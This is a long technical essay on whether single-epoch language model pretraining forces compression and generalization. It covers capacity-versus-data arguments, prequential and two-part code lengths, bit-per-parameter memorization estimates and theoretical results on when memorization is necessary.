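# Model capacity, data size and the pressure to compress in single-epoch language model pretraining

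## The argument that one pass over the data forces a model to compress

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are short words, fragments of longer ones, and punctuation marks. The network's computation depends on its parameters, or weights, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has billions or trillions of them. During pretraining, the long first stage of a model's development, a program runs the network over text and adjusts the weights to improve the predictions.

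The loss measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text. For each token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to that token. Base-2 logarithms give the loss in bits, so a token with a predicted probability of one half has a loss of one bit, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand has a loss of about ten bits. After each batch of text, the training program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss on that batch. An epoch is one full pass over the training corpus. In single-epoch pretraining, the model is trained on its corpus about once, so most of the text in each batch is new.

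A model can lower its loss by generalizing or by memorizing. It generalizes when it learns regularities that hold across the data and uses them to predict data it has not seen. It memorizes when it stores information about particular training items beyond what the general pattern would predict. For example, a model that has learned to add can complete a sum that appears nowhere in its training text, while memorizing a telephone number helps it complete that number but not the next one in the directory.

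Many researchers believe that the sheer size of modern corpora settles which of the two a language model must rely on. The proportions are certainly lopsided. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that trained on 33 trillion tokens, about 21 tokens per parameter, and a smaller one with 284 billion parameters that trained on 32 trillion, or about 113. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, report nearly 27 trillion tokens for a model with 31.6 billion parameters, which comes to more than 800. (All three models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token; these ratios count every parameter.)

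### When networks had room to spare

Unlike language models trained for a single epoch, the image classifiers of the mid-2010s had far more parameters than training images and saw each image many times. Textbook theory predicted that they would memorize their training sets and fail on new images, so the puzzle was why they generalized.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how much neural networks could memorize. They replaced every label in standard image datasets with a random one, then trained ordinary networks on the result without changing the training settings. One network with about 1.65 million parameters matched all 50,000 random labels in CIFAR10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. It scored 9.78% on new pictures, about what guessing would give. On ImageNet, which has nearly 1.3 million pictures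 in a thousand classes, a larger network matched 95.20% of the random labels. Networks also fitted pictures made of pure noise.

These networks were overparameterized, meaning they had enough parameters to fit every training example exactly, even with random labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a simple two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can fit any labelling of *n* examples, where *d* is the number of values that describe each example. A random choice among CIFAR10's ten labels carries about 3.3 bits, so random labels for all 50,000 training examples carry about 166,000 bits, only roughly a tenth of a bit per parameter.

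With the true labels, the same network under the same settings also reached 100% on its training pictures, but this time it scored 85.75% on new ones. It generalized even though it had enough capacity to memorize the whole training set. The usual methods for preventing memorization don't explain this, since adding weight decay, which keeps the weights small, and randomly cropped copies of the pictures raised the score only to 89.05%. So a shortage of capacity cannot be the only thing that makes networks generalize.

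*Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes several other explanations for generalization that do not involve capacity. Simple functions may take up a much larger share of the possible weight settings than complicated ones, so a search through those settings tends to find them. Training also picks up shared patterns sooner than oddities, because a pattern common to thousands of examples pushes the weights the same way thousands of times, while an oddity pushes them only occasionally. Anyone who attributes a language model's generalization to its limited capacity has to show that these other factors do not explain it.

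In the random-label experiment, the labels stayed the same from epoch to epoch, and the network began to fit them only after several passes through the training set. Storing an arbitrary label lowers the loss only if the same image appears again. A language model trained for one epoch sees most of its training examples only once, so storing their arbitrary details rarely lowers its loss. The argument that a single pass forces compression starts from this difference.

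### The argument in four steps

1. The training corpus holds far more information than the weights can.
2. The model meets most of the text only once.
3. Its loss can therefore fall only through regularities that carry over to text it has not yet met.
4. To hold so many regularities in so few weights, the model must learn compact, general algorithms.

The mismatch in size between the model and its training data is hard to dispute. In the 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calculated that the weights of Meta's Llama 3 70B, at their full size of 16 bits each, come to 0.07 bits for each of the 15 trillion tokens in its training data. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 17 bits. Both figures are too high, because experiments that fill networks to their limit show that they store only a few bits per parameter,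 and because much of the web is repetitive and easy to predict. The gap remains after correcting for both, so the model cannot store the corpus verbatim. But 70 billion parameters at two bits each would still hold about 17 gigabytes, enough for a very large number of separate facts.

Models train on each text only roughly once, and recent training runs have moved further from a single pass. In their main phase, Droste and colleagues trained on about 20 trillion tokens from a pool of 23 trillion, so part of the pool went unused. They then made slightly more than one pass over a smaller pool of better text. The pool sizes already count any repeats of individual sources. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes a first training stage of four epochs over 570 billion unique tokens, on the reasoning that repeating good text can work better than using worse text once. Synthetic data can also introduce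 repetition. For the models in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated more than eight trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web text. If the corpus includes both an original and its paraphrase, the model trains on the same fact twice in one pass.

Direct comparisons of one pass with many are the natural test of this part of the argument, because a second pass would be worthless if the first had extracted everything useful. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained small models for up to sixteen epochs and measured how well they predicted fresh text. A token on its second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a new one, so the models had missed much of what they could have learned from the text on the first pass.

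The inference that a model must learn regularities because it sees each text only once is sound at its core. During a single pass, the training program computes the loss on each batch before it updates the weights on that batch, so the loss is always measured on text the model has not yet trained on. Memorizing an earlier batch therefore helps only if something from it recurs. Many facts do recur. Thousands of documents state that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and a model that has stored this fact will predict the next such document better. The model has to store the fact individually because no rule derives "Canberra" from "Australia", but doing so lowers the loss on new text, as learning any other regularity does.

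Even in a single pass, each update raises the probability of the exact text in the batch, whether or not that text will appear again, because the optimizer has no information about future batches. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, told Patel that a model can recite a random string after training on it for only an iteration or two. If so, showing a model each text once removes most of the benefit of memorization but doesn't prevent it. Measuring how much memorized text survives to the end of training requires testing what finished models can recall word for word.

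The argument combines two separate pressures, limited capacity and lack of repetition. Even a network of unlimited size, if trained on its corpus only once, would benefit only from learning what carries over to new text. A tiny network couldn't store all of a large corpus even after fifty passes. Experiments that vary the number of parameters while keeping the data fixed can help separate the two effects. Examples include experiments with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, and models with added lookup memory.

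The last step, from storing regularities compactly to learning a general algorithm, is the most open to doubt. A model that needs to store regularities compactly could learn a general algorithm, but it could also learn many narrow rules that each work on a limited set of inputs, or ignore whatever is rare. The first three steps give no reason to expect one of these over the others. Memorization and generalization also need not compete. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) followed both through training and concluded that they appear in parallel. By the time scores on a grammar test levelled off, the models could already reproduce more than 80% of the tokens that the study counted as memorized. Evidence on whether models learn general algorithms has to come chiefly from toy models and from studies of the circuits inside trained networks,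 including networks trained on the board game Othello and on arithmetic.

### Sutskever, Mitchell and Karpathy

The best-known statement of the hopeful view comes from Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, in a public conversation with NVIDIA's Jensen Huang in March 2023. In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he argues that a network has to learn "some representation of the process that produced the text" to compress the statistical correlations in text really well, even though next-word prediction may look like merely collecting those correlations. He describes text as a projection of the world, a remark that NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) also reports. On this view, a good enough predictor recovers something of the world from the text.

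Sutskever gave the example of a detective novel whose last page breaks off just before the culprit's name. To predict that name well, a reader has to have followed the plot. As evidence, he cited an early OpenAI network that learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. Researchers found a single neuron in it that tracked whether the review was favourable, though nobody had trained the network to judge that. This evidence is limited because sentiment affects a great many of the words in a review, so a predictor gains a lot by tracking it. One such neuron does not establish that networks also learn to track causes that matter less often. Sutskever again made compression the core concept in a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, which The Decoder covered in *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning*.

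Sutskever's claim is about how well the model predicts the data and does not depend on small weights. In the same conversation, he said he strongly believed that "bigger is better". People who argue from limited storage take his conclusion but give a different cause for it.

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2025) accepts the link between compression and abstraction but doubts that it applies to language models. She quotes Sutskever's claim that a network learns a "compressed, abstract, usable representation" of the world, and contrasts it with the view of researchers who attribute the success of language models to approximate retrieval from a vast store of training text. She thinks human understanding also involves compressed models, which people can run in their heads to see what would happen. Following a scale by Jacob Andreas of MIT, she places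 intermediate cases between a lookup table and a full simulator, so rote recall and real understanding are not the only possibilities.

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell (2025) guesses that people have to form abstract models because their working memory is limited, their thinking is slow, energy is scarce and their environment keeps changing. A network with enough parameters can instead hold an enormous number of specific rules, and she suggests that engineers may have to constrain such networks to make them abstract the way people do. Her guess concerns how much a model has to abstract, since a model can be far too small to store its corpus and still be large enough to do most of what it does without general rules.

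In a July 2024 post that Willison (2024) reproduced, Karpathy wrote that models at the time were so large because "we're asking them to memorize the internet". He compared pretraining to a closed-book exam in which a model must recite arbitrary passages given their first few words. He said the training text contains examples of thinking, but they are "entangled" with knowledge, so a model has to learn both. He expected models to grow first, then shrink once large models could rewrite the training data into a cleaner form.

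By the time of his interview with Patel, Karpathy was describing pretraining as two unrelated processes, in which the network picks up knowledge and also builds small circuits and algorithms from the patterns in the text. He called what the weights retain "a hazy recollection" of the documents, but thought most of the compression is "memory work instead of cognitive work". Like Mitchell, he thinks that poor memory forces people to look for patterns. He would like to strip much of the knowledge out of models and keep the algorithms. He thought a billion parameters might be enough for them, but this was an intuition, since nobody had yet built such a model.

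The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, agrees that too much memorization hinders abstraction but proposes the opposite remedy, which is to train much larger networks on much less data. The idea comes from grokking, in which a small network memorizes a set of arithmetic problems and then, after much more training, learns to solve new ones too. Gwern imagines perhaps 100 trillion parameters and a corpus of about 100 million words, or a million parameters per word. Goedecke, in *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI*, thinks the idea is worth trying but points to discouraging evidence. A yearly contest to train models on very small corpora has produced no leap in generalization, and neither has an experiment with nine billion parameters. Gwern could answer that those models were far too small. The proposal remains speculative, but it shows that having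 too little capacity for the data is only one of the conditions people have suggested as the cause of abstraction.

### Three things a crowded network might do

A small network training on a list of sums too long for it to store one by one might learn a shared algorithm, a single procedure for adding that works for every sum on the list. It would then also get sums right that were never on the list, and damage to the procedure would spoil its answers to all of them.

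The model might instead store the separate answers in overlapping patterns of weights that take less space per sum. This would raise its score on the list without changing its score on new sums.

The model might instead leave most of the detail unlearned, answering the sums that came up often and guessing at the rest. *Learning Is Forgetting; LLM Training as Lossy Compression* similarly proposes that language models in general are best described as retaining only the information relevant to their objective over training.

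All three are compression in some sense, but the argument is meant to show only that the model learns a shared algorithm. A real model may well do all three at once, learning a procedure for addition, storing capital cities densely, and keeping almost nothing from the telephone directory.

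## Theory: why prediction is compression, and which code length training minimizes

Lossless compression means rewriting data in fewer bits so that someone else can recover it exactly. If a sender and a receiver share a model that predicts the next token, the sender can use few bits for tokens the model gives a high probability and more for the rest, so the better the model predicts a text, the shorter the message.

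### From probabilities to bits

The receiver must know where one code word ends and the next begins, so no code word may be the beginning of another. This makes short code words scarce. If the sender uses the single bit 0 for one token, every other code word must start with 1, so that token takes up half of the available strings. A two-bit code word takes up a quarter, and a three-bit one an eighth. These shares can add up to at most one, and probabilities add up to one, so the sender can give each token a share equal to its probability. A token of probability *p* then gets a code word of log₂(1/*p*) bits. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no code has a shorter average length when the probabilities are correct.

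Two models predict the text "Paris is in France" using a vocabulary of 16 words. Model A gives every word a probability of 1/16 at every step. Model B has learned a little about which words tend to follow others.

| Token | Model A | Bits | Model B | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1/16 | 4 | 1/16 | 4 |
| is | 1/16 | 4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| in | 1/16 | 4 | 1/4 | 2 |
| France | 1/16 | 4 | 1/2 | 1 |
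| Whole text | 1/65,536 | 16 | 1/256 | 8 |

The code lengths are whole numbers of bits because all the probabilities are powers of one half. With other probabilities, rounding each code length up would waste up to a bit per token. Arithmetic coding avoids this by turning the whole text into one number between 0 and 1. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the 16 words in proportion to the probabilities model B gives them, and keeps the part for "Paris", which is 1/16 wide. The sender then divides that part in the same way and keeps the half for "is", which is 1/32 wide. After "in" the width is 1/128, and after "France" it is 1/256. Finally, the sender transmits a binary fraction that identifies this last interval, which takes about eight bits. The receiver runs the same model, sees which part the number lies in, writes down "Paris", and repeats the procedure for the next word.

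The overhead is at most about two bits for the whole text, however long it is, so the message is almost exactly as long as the sum of the model's losses on the tokens. For this reason, *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) calls the standard training loss a "maximum-compression objective". Conversely, a compressor such as gzip can be used to predict text by measuring how much each possible next byte would lengthen the compressed file and giving higher probabilities to the bytes that lengthen it least.

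Model B's average loss is 2 bits per token. Training programs usually use natural logarithms instead, which give the loss in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) puts a typical language model's training loss at around 2 nats per token, or 2.9 bits. Assigning equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.8 nats, or 15.6 bits, so such a model compresses its text to a little under a fifth of the length that equal probabilities would give.

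### Kolmogorov complexity and minimum description length

All this assumes that the receiver already has the model. A fair measure of compression should include the size of whatever the receiver needs to decode the text.

The strictest such measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string and then stops. The first million digits of pi have low complexity because a short program can calculate them, while a million coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list itself. Changing the programming language changes a string's complexity by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the string. No algorithm can compute the complexity of every string.

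The minimum description length (MDL) principle is a workable substitute. A researcher picks a family of models and chooses from it the model that minimizes the bits needed to describe the model plus the bits for the data given the model. By this measure, a more complicated model is better only if it saves more bits on the data than it adds to its own description.

A model can fit data without compressing it. Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers to match tens of thousands of random labels, but Blier and Ollivier (2018) prove in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* that almost no random labelling has a code noticeably shorter than the plain list, whatever method the sender uses, because there are too few short programs. A network that memorizes random labels moves the information into its weights without shortening the total description.

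### Two ways to pay for a model

The most direct way to apply MDL is a two-part code. The sender transmits the trained weights θ, then the data, using the model with those weights:

two-part length = *L*(θ) + Σₜ log₂ 1/*p*(*x*ₜ | θ)

Here *L*(θ) is the number of bits for the weights and *x*ₜ is the *t*-th batch of data.

With a prequential code, the sender never transmits the weights. Both sides start with the same untrained network, the same training program and the same random seed. The sender encodes the first batch with the untrained network, and the receiver decodes it. Both then train their copies on that batch, which leaves them with identical networks, and use these for the second batch. By the end, the receiver has all the data and can also reproduce the trained model. If θₜ₋₁ stands for the weights after the first *t* − 1 batches, then:

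prequential length = Σₜ log₂ 1/*p*(*x*ₜ | θₜ₋₁)

In single-epoch pretraining, the training program already records these terms as losses, so the prequential code length of the corpus is the area under the loss curve. This holds only for the first pass. By the second pass, the receiver has already decoded the whole corpus, so further losses don't count toward the code length.

Blier and Ollivier compared the two codes on the labels of MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. A plain list of the labels takes 199,000 bits. A two-part code with 32 bits per weight took more than 8.6 million bits for an accurate network, over forty times as many as the plain list. The best prequential code, which used a different network, took 4,100 bits. They concluded that "the number of parameters is not an obstacle to compression".

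The two codes can also disagree about which model is better. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, list the constants of a scaling law, a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to many language model training runs. It gives the loss in nats for *N* parameters and *D* training tokens:

loss = 1.69 + (49.1 million/*N*)^0.339 + (1.49 billion/*D*)^0.285

Suppose one model has a billion parameters and another has ten billion, and both train once on 100 billion tokens. The formula puts their final losses at 2.35 and 2.16 nats, or 3.39 and 3.11 bits. Averaged over the whole run, the formula's last term is about 1.4 times its final value. The resulting code lengths, in billions of bits, are:

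| | 1 billion parameters | 10 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, at 16 bits each | 16.0 | 160.0 |
| Data, given the final weights | 339.3 | 311.1 |
| Two-part length | 355.3 | 471.1 |
| Prequential length | 356.6 | 328.5 |

The two-part code favours the small model by a wide margin, and the prequential code favours the large one. (The calculation uses a formula for where separate runs end as if it were the loss curve of a single run, an approximation that Finzi and colleagues also make.)

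With more data, the larger model would give the shorter total length under both codes, including the one that counts every weight. It saves about 0.28 bits per token, so it makes up for its extra 144 billion bits of weights after roughly 510 billion tokens. Current models train on tens of trillions. A corpus that large puts pressure on a model of fixed size, but it also justifies the extra bits needed to describe a larger model.

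### What one-pass training rewards

Each training step changes the weights in the direction that would have lowered the loss on the current batch, and engineers mostly choose their settings for a low final loss, so training doesn't strictly minimize the prequential length as a whole. The loss is still a code length for data, and it doesn't include the number of parameters. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) also notes that prequential coding has no penalty for model complexity. Common additions such as weight decay favour small weights, but not necessarily few weights or a short description of them. Researchers who want training to favour short descriptions have to add a penalty for length.

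A large model's size can still increase its code length indirectly, if it makes the model learn slowly at first. In Blier and Ollivier's tests on CIFAR10, the best network was predicting new labels better than a uniform guess after 1,000 images, but it took 5,000 to make up for the extra bits it had used before that.

The prequential code length also includes the extra bits needed to encode examples before the model has learned to predict them. Suppose a model is trained on addition problems, and each answer takes five bits to encode when the model can't predict it. If the model memorizes individual answers, each new problem still takes about five bits. If it learns to add after a few hundred examples, it saves those bits on every later problem. One-pass training therefore favors learning a general rule, but the saving would be the same if the model used a billion weights to add when a thousand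 would be enough.

"The model compresses" can mean that the model gives a short code for the data, which falling loss measures, or that the model itself has a short description. Sutskever's argument concerns the first meaning. The claim that limited storage forces a network to find compact algorithms depends on something closer to the second, and low loss alone doesn't establish that the model has a short description.

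Blier and Ollivier suggest subtracting the code length of the data under the final weights from the prequential length of the same data, and treating the difference as the information that the weights hold about the data. On a graph, this is the area between the loss curve and its final level. In the example above, it is about 17 billion bits for both models. For the smaller model, that is 17 bits per parameter, more than the 16 bits that store each weight, so the difference can't be a literal measure of what the weights contain.

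The same caution applies to real models. Finzi and colleagues (2025) computed this remainder for the Pythia models, an open family with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and found that it was larger than the size of the weights rounded to a few bits each. But the remainder grew more slowly than the number of parameters, and they expected it to become smaller than the rounded weights at around 20 to 30 billion parameters. They also acknowledged that the shape of the loss curve is evidence that a model's complexity is low but doesn't explain why.

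*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the subtraction is awkward because every bit of a prequential message encodes data, and none is set aside for the model. The paper proves that the remainder is, on average, an upper bound on a certain description length for the trained weights, but only for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly. A language model that has seen its corpus once does not come close to fitting it that well. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by using a code for the model alone.

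### Language models as compressors, with and without their weights

In 2023, Delétang and colleagues put the equivalence between prediction and compression into practice by connecting language models to an arithmetic coder. They compressed a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech, in pieces of 2,048 bytes. Their largest model, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, reduced the Wikipedia text to 8.3% of its original size, against 32.3% for gzip. Although Chinchilla was trained mainly on text, it also reduced the images to 48.0% and the speech to 21.0%. The best results for PNG and FLAC, formats designed for images and audio, were 58.5% and 30.3%.

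Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so its score on text may partly reflect recall. Recall is a much less likely explanation for its scores on images and speech. Delétang and colleagues attribute those to in-context learning, in which a model picks up patterns from its input without changing its weights.

Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so counting them makes the compressed Wikipedia file about 140 times the size of the original (14,008.3%). A transformer with only 3.2 million parameters, trained on the first tenth of the same file, compressed it to 17.7% of its original size, weights included. In these experiments, each dataset size had a best model size, beyond which extra parameters added more bytes than they saved.

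Both results are correct, and they correspond to the two meanings of compression. Counting all of Chinchilla's weights against a single gigabyte is harsh, since the same weights could compress any number of other files. Delétang and colleagues estimate that models of this kind need terabytes of data before the space they save exceeds the size of their weights. But we can't tell from the first result whether the model has a short description.

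In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) looked for models that compress well even when their weights count toward the compressed size. They trained transformers of 0.8 to 40.3 megabytes on 165 gigabytes of text, images, audio or mixtures of these, then tested the models on a gigabyte of each kind from sources outside the training data. The best model reduced audio to 49% of its original size, weights included, compared with 54% for FLAC. The models also beat the standard compressors on text and images when they had trained on that kind of data, but they did not beat them on kinds of data missing from their training.

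A simple version of the capacity argument would predict the opposite. The small models had far more data per parameter than Chinchilla, yet only Chinchilla carried over from text to images and sound. The comparison is loose because the models also differed in their training data and in how they processed their input, but it gives no evidence that tight storage by itself makes a model more general.

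A more recent contest, described in OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, set a fixed limit on size. The weights and training code together had to fit into 16 megabytes, and training was limited to ten minutes on eight processors. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), who analyze 2,037 submissions in *Parameter Golf*, explain that the score was the number of bits per byte of unseen text. Since size didn't affect the score, entrants had no reason to use less space than the limit, only to use it well.

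### Good compression without a compact algorithm

Even a compressor that does well when its own size is counted may contain nothing worth calling a general algorithm. PAQ8, a program that predates large language models, compresses well without needing grammar or arithmetic. It combines the predictions of many simple models, most of which look for earlier places in the file where similar characters occurred and predict that the same thing will follow.

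The compression argument seems right about what a perfect predictor would need. Once a model has used up the easy regularities that matching can capture, it can improve only by doing harder things, such as following the plot of Sutskever's detective novel. The argument is much weaker as evidence about an actual model, because the rare tokens that call for such abilities hardly affect the average loss. If the answers to sums make up one token in 10,000, and predicting them perfectly saves five bits each, then learning to do so lowers the average loss by 0.0005 bits per token. A table of answers that covers 95% of the sums in the text achieves nearly all of that reduction, so two models with almost the same loss could handle a new sum very differently.

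The shortest description of some data may also be of no use to a network. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi and colleagues trained language models on cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. The models had to predict the state of a row after 48 steps. They learned rule 15 almost at once and made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54 they kept improving with more computation and learned a good deal of structure. The programs that generate the three datasets are equally short, since each rule is a table of just eight entries, but a network can do only a limited amount of computation for each prediction. When it can't run the short program, it may have to learn many partial regularities instead.

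With unlimited time, a short program could play perfect chess by searching every possible continuation. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, has to choose its moves with far less computation, and its networks use tens of millions of parameters to do so.

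## Theory: what counting bits proves and what it leaves open

The amount a model can retain about each token of its training text depends on how much each parameter can store and how many tokens there are for each parameter:

storage per token = bits per parameter ÷ tokens per parameter

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on random data until they could store no more, and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. The classic estimate of the compute-optimal ratio, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, is about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a model has about 0.18 bits of storage per token. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens has 1,875 tokens per parameter, which leaves about 0.002 bits per token.

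Other experiments give figures lower than 3.6 bits. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) lists estimates of 1 and 2 bits, depending on how often each fact appeared during training, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits in a different setup. Any of these figures would make the storage per token even smaller.

Capacity also has a hard upper limit, because weights that take up *k* bits in total have at most 2^*k* possible settings and so can't distinguish more than 2^*k* different corpora. For ordinary 16-bit weights, this means at most 16 bits per parameter. The true limit is lower because some weight values are much more common than others. In *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters and found only about 11 to 12 bits of information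 in each 16-bit weight.

| Bits per parameter | Storage per token at 20 tokens per parameter | Storage per token at 1,875 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 (measured with random data) | 0.18 | 0.0019 |
| 12 (weights after lossless compression) | 0.60 | 0.0064 |
| 16 (weights as stored) | 0.80 | 0.0085 |

To reproduce a text exactly, a model that already knows the general patterns of language would have to store whatever it still can't predict, which is measured by its loss on new text. *Float8@2bits* (2026) reports a perplexity of 7.08 on web text for the original LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits, so the loss is about 2.8 bits per token. Storing 0.18 bits per token would cover about 6% of that, and storing 0.0019 bits would cover less than a thousandth. Even if each parameter could hold 16 useful bits, which is impossible,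 these shares would rise to only 28% and 0.3%.

So a model can't store most of its training text, except where the text repeats and one copy is enough. If it used its weights for nothing else, the 8-billion-parameter model could still store about 10 billion tokens, or roughly 75,000 long books, at 3.6 bits per parameter and 2.8 bits per token.

### How a model might spend too few bits

Morris and colleagues suggest, as one theory, that once a model can no longer memorize texts individually, it has to share information between them to save space, and that this leads to generalization. The bit count doesn't settle whether this is right, because an average of 0.18 bits per token is also compatible with a model that stores a few popular texts exactly and nothing of the rest.

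In *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked out how an ideal model would divide a fixed number of bits. In their simplified setting, knowledge comes in separate clusters, a few common and most rare. Each extra bit given to a cluster cuts the remaining error there by a constant factor, so the next bit should go to the cluster where the remaining error multiplied by the cluster's frequency is largest. Common clusters get bits until this product falls to the level of the rarer ones, and clusters beyond a certain rarity get none. The number of clusters that get any bits grows roughly in proportion to the total number of bits.

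Their experiments followed the same pattern. Models of different sizes trained on facts about synthetic individuals, some of whom appeared far more often than others. The small models learned only the facts about the most frequent individuals. Below a certain frequency they learned none, even with ample training, and this threshold was lower for larger models.

The theory assumes that knowing one cluster doesn't help with another, so there is no shared algorithm for its ideal model to learn. It does show that a shortage of bits can make a model learn selectively without making it more general.

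Narrow rules could also use up a model's capacity. Suppose a corpus often gives the weekday of a date. A model could learn the calendar algorithm, which works for any date, or store a list of weekdays for famous dates. Say the algorithm takes 50,000 bits of weights, each stored date takes 20 bits, and the thousand most famous dates make up 90% of the mentions. A model with 30,000 bits to spare has room only for the list, which takes 20,000 bits, while a model with 60,000 would do better with the algorithm. In this case, tighter storage makes the model less general.

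If the corpus mentioned every date of the past two centuries equally often, a full list would take about 1.5 million bits, and the algorithm would take far fewer. Scarce storage favours a general algorithm when the algorithm is shorter than the list of cases that matter. This depends on the data and on how efficiently a network can represent the algorithm, and the ratio of parameters to tokens measures neither.

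### Scarce storage and absent reward

So far, the only reason not to memorize has been that a stored item takes up capacity that could be used for something else. Single-pass training adds a second reason, the lack of repetition, and a simple calculation separates the two.

Suppose an item takes *b* bits to store, saves *s* bits of loss each time it returns, and will return *k* times. Storing it saves *ks* bits of loss, or *ks*/*b* per bit of storage. If storage is scarce, the item is worth keeping only if this ratio is higher than for other uses of the same space, but if storage is unlimited, anything that returns at all is worth keeping. The text of a popular software licence returns thousands of times, while a random password in a configuration file probably never does, so storing the password saves nothing, no matter how much room the model has.

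Aitchison (2024), in *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes*, gives a formal version of this second reason. Write *w* for the current weights, *L*(*w*) for the average loss on all text from the same source, and *Q* for the probability the model gives to the token *y* that follows a context *x*. For a fresh batch of *B* examples,

E[ −(1/*B*) Σ log *Q*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) | *w* ] = *L*(*w*)

The loss on a batch is an unbiased estimate of the loss on new text as long as the batch is independent of the current weights. This holds during a first pass, because no earlier update has used the batch. With small enough steps, training then moves toward a low loss on new text, even though the program only computes the loss on training text. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) similarly notes that in one-epoch training, the average training loss over the last few batches is approximately the test loss.

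From the second epoch on, the weights already depend on the batch, and the equation fails. Training now improves the fit to a finite list of examples. The best possible fit gives probability one to the token that followed each unique context, such as "nine" in a document that says a meeting starts at nine. In the first epoch, the lowest expected loss comes from giving each hour its true probability in contexts like that one.

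Aitchison's argument does not involve the number of parameters, so it applies to networks of any size. Good performance on new text after one epoch is therefore weak evidence that limited capacity made the model generalize.

Duplicate documents break the independence that the argument relies on. A low loss on new text also doesn't mean that the model has memorized little, because new text repeats many facts the model has already seen.

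### When good prediction requires memorizing

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) argues that on many natural datasets a learner has to memorize rare examples to get close to the best possible accuracy. Feldman counts an example's label as memorized if the model predicts it correctly after training on that example but probably wouldn't have otherwise.

In the theory, data come from many small groups, such as photographs of one bird species from one angle. The learner isn't given the frequency of each group in advance. In the simplest version, every group has its own label, which the learner can only guess until its training data include a member of that group.

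Feldman considers 50,000 training examples drawn from 50,000 groups. Each group's frequency is proportional to one over its rank, a pattern called Zipf's law that also roughly describes word frequencies. About 17% of the examples, or 8,500, are then singletons, the only members of their group in the training set. The average true frequency of a singleton's group is 0.47 in 50,000, so these groups together make up about 8% of new examples (8,500 × 0.47/50,000). If there are ten equally common labels, a learner that ignores the singletons will guess correctly on a tenth of the new examples from these groups and lose about 7 percentage points of accuracy. Even the best possible learner gets 15% of new examples wrong, because of the groups it has never seen.

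Memorizing only the singletons that will prove useful would take fewer bits. With these frequencies, about 29% of the singletons come from groups that make up at least one in 100,000 examples, and those groups account for about two-thirds of the benefit. Most of the others come from groups that will rarely appear again. But the learner can't tell from a single example which kind it has, so it has to memorize them all.

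This result depends on the shape of the tail. Feldman also proves that if no groups have frequencies near one in *n*, where *n* is the number of training examples, then ignoring singletons adds almost no error. There is some direct evidence that the tail matters in practice. Feldman describes later work with Chiyuan Zhang in which removing memorized examples from standard image datasets significantly lowered the accuracy of the resulting models.

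*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) extends the argument from labels to the full content of examples. In one of its tasks, an abstract version of language modelling, each group has its own hidden string of random bits. A training example names a group and shows the beginning of that group's string, cut off at a random point, with a few bits flipped by noise. At test time, the learner sees another such beginning and has to predict the next bit.

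A learner with only one example from a group can't predict where the test will stop, so it has to store nearly all of that example, including the flipped bits. For strings of 1,000 bits, this averages about 500 bits per singleton (the only example from its group). If there are as many groups as examples and all groups are equally common, about 37% of the examples are singletons, so the model has to store an average of roughly 180 bits per training example to perform nearly as well as possible.

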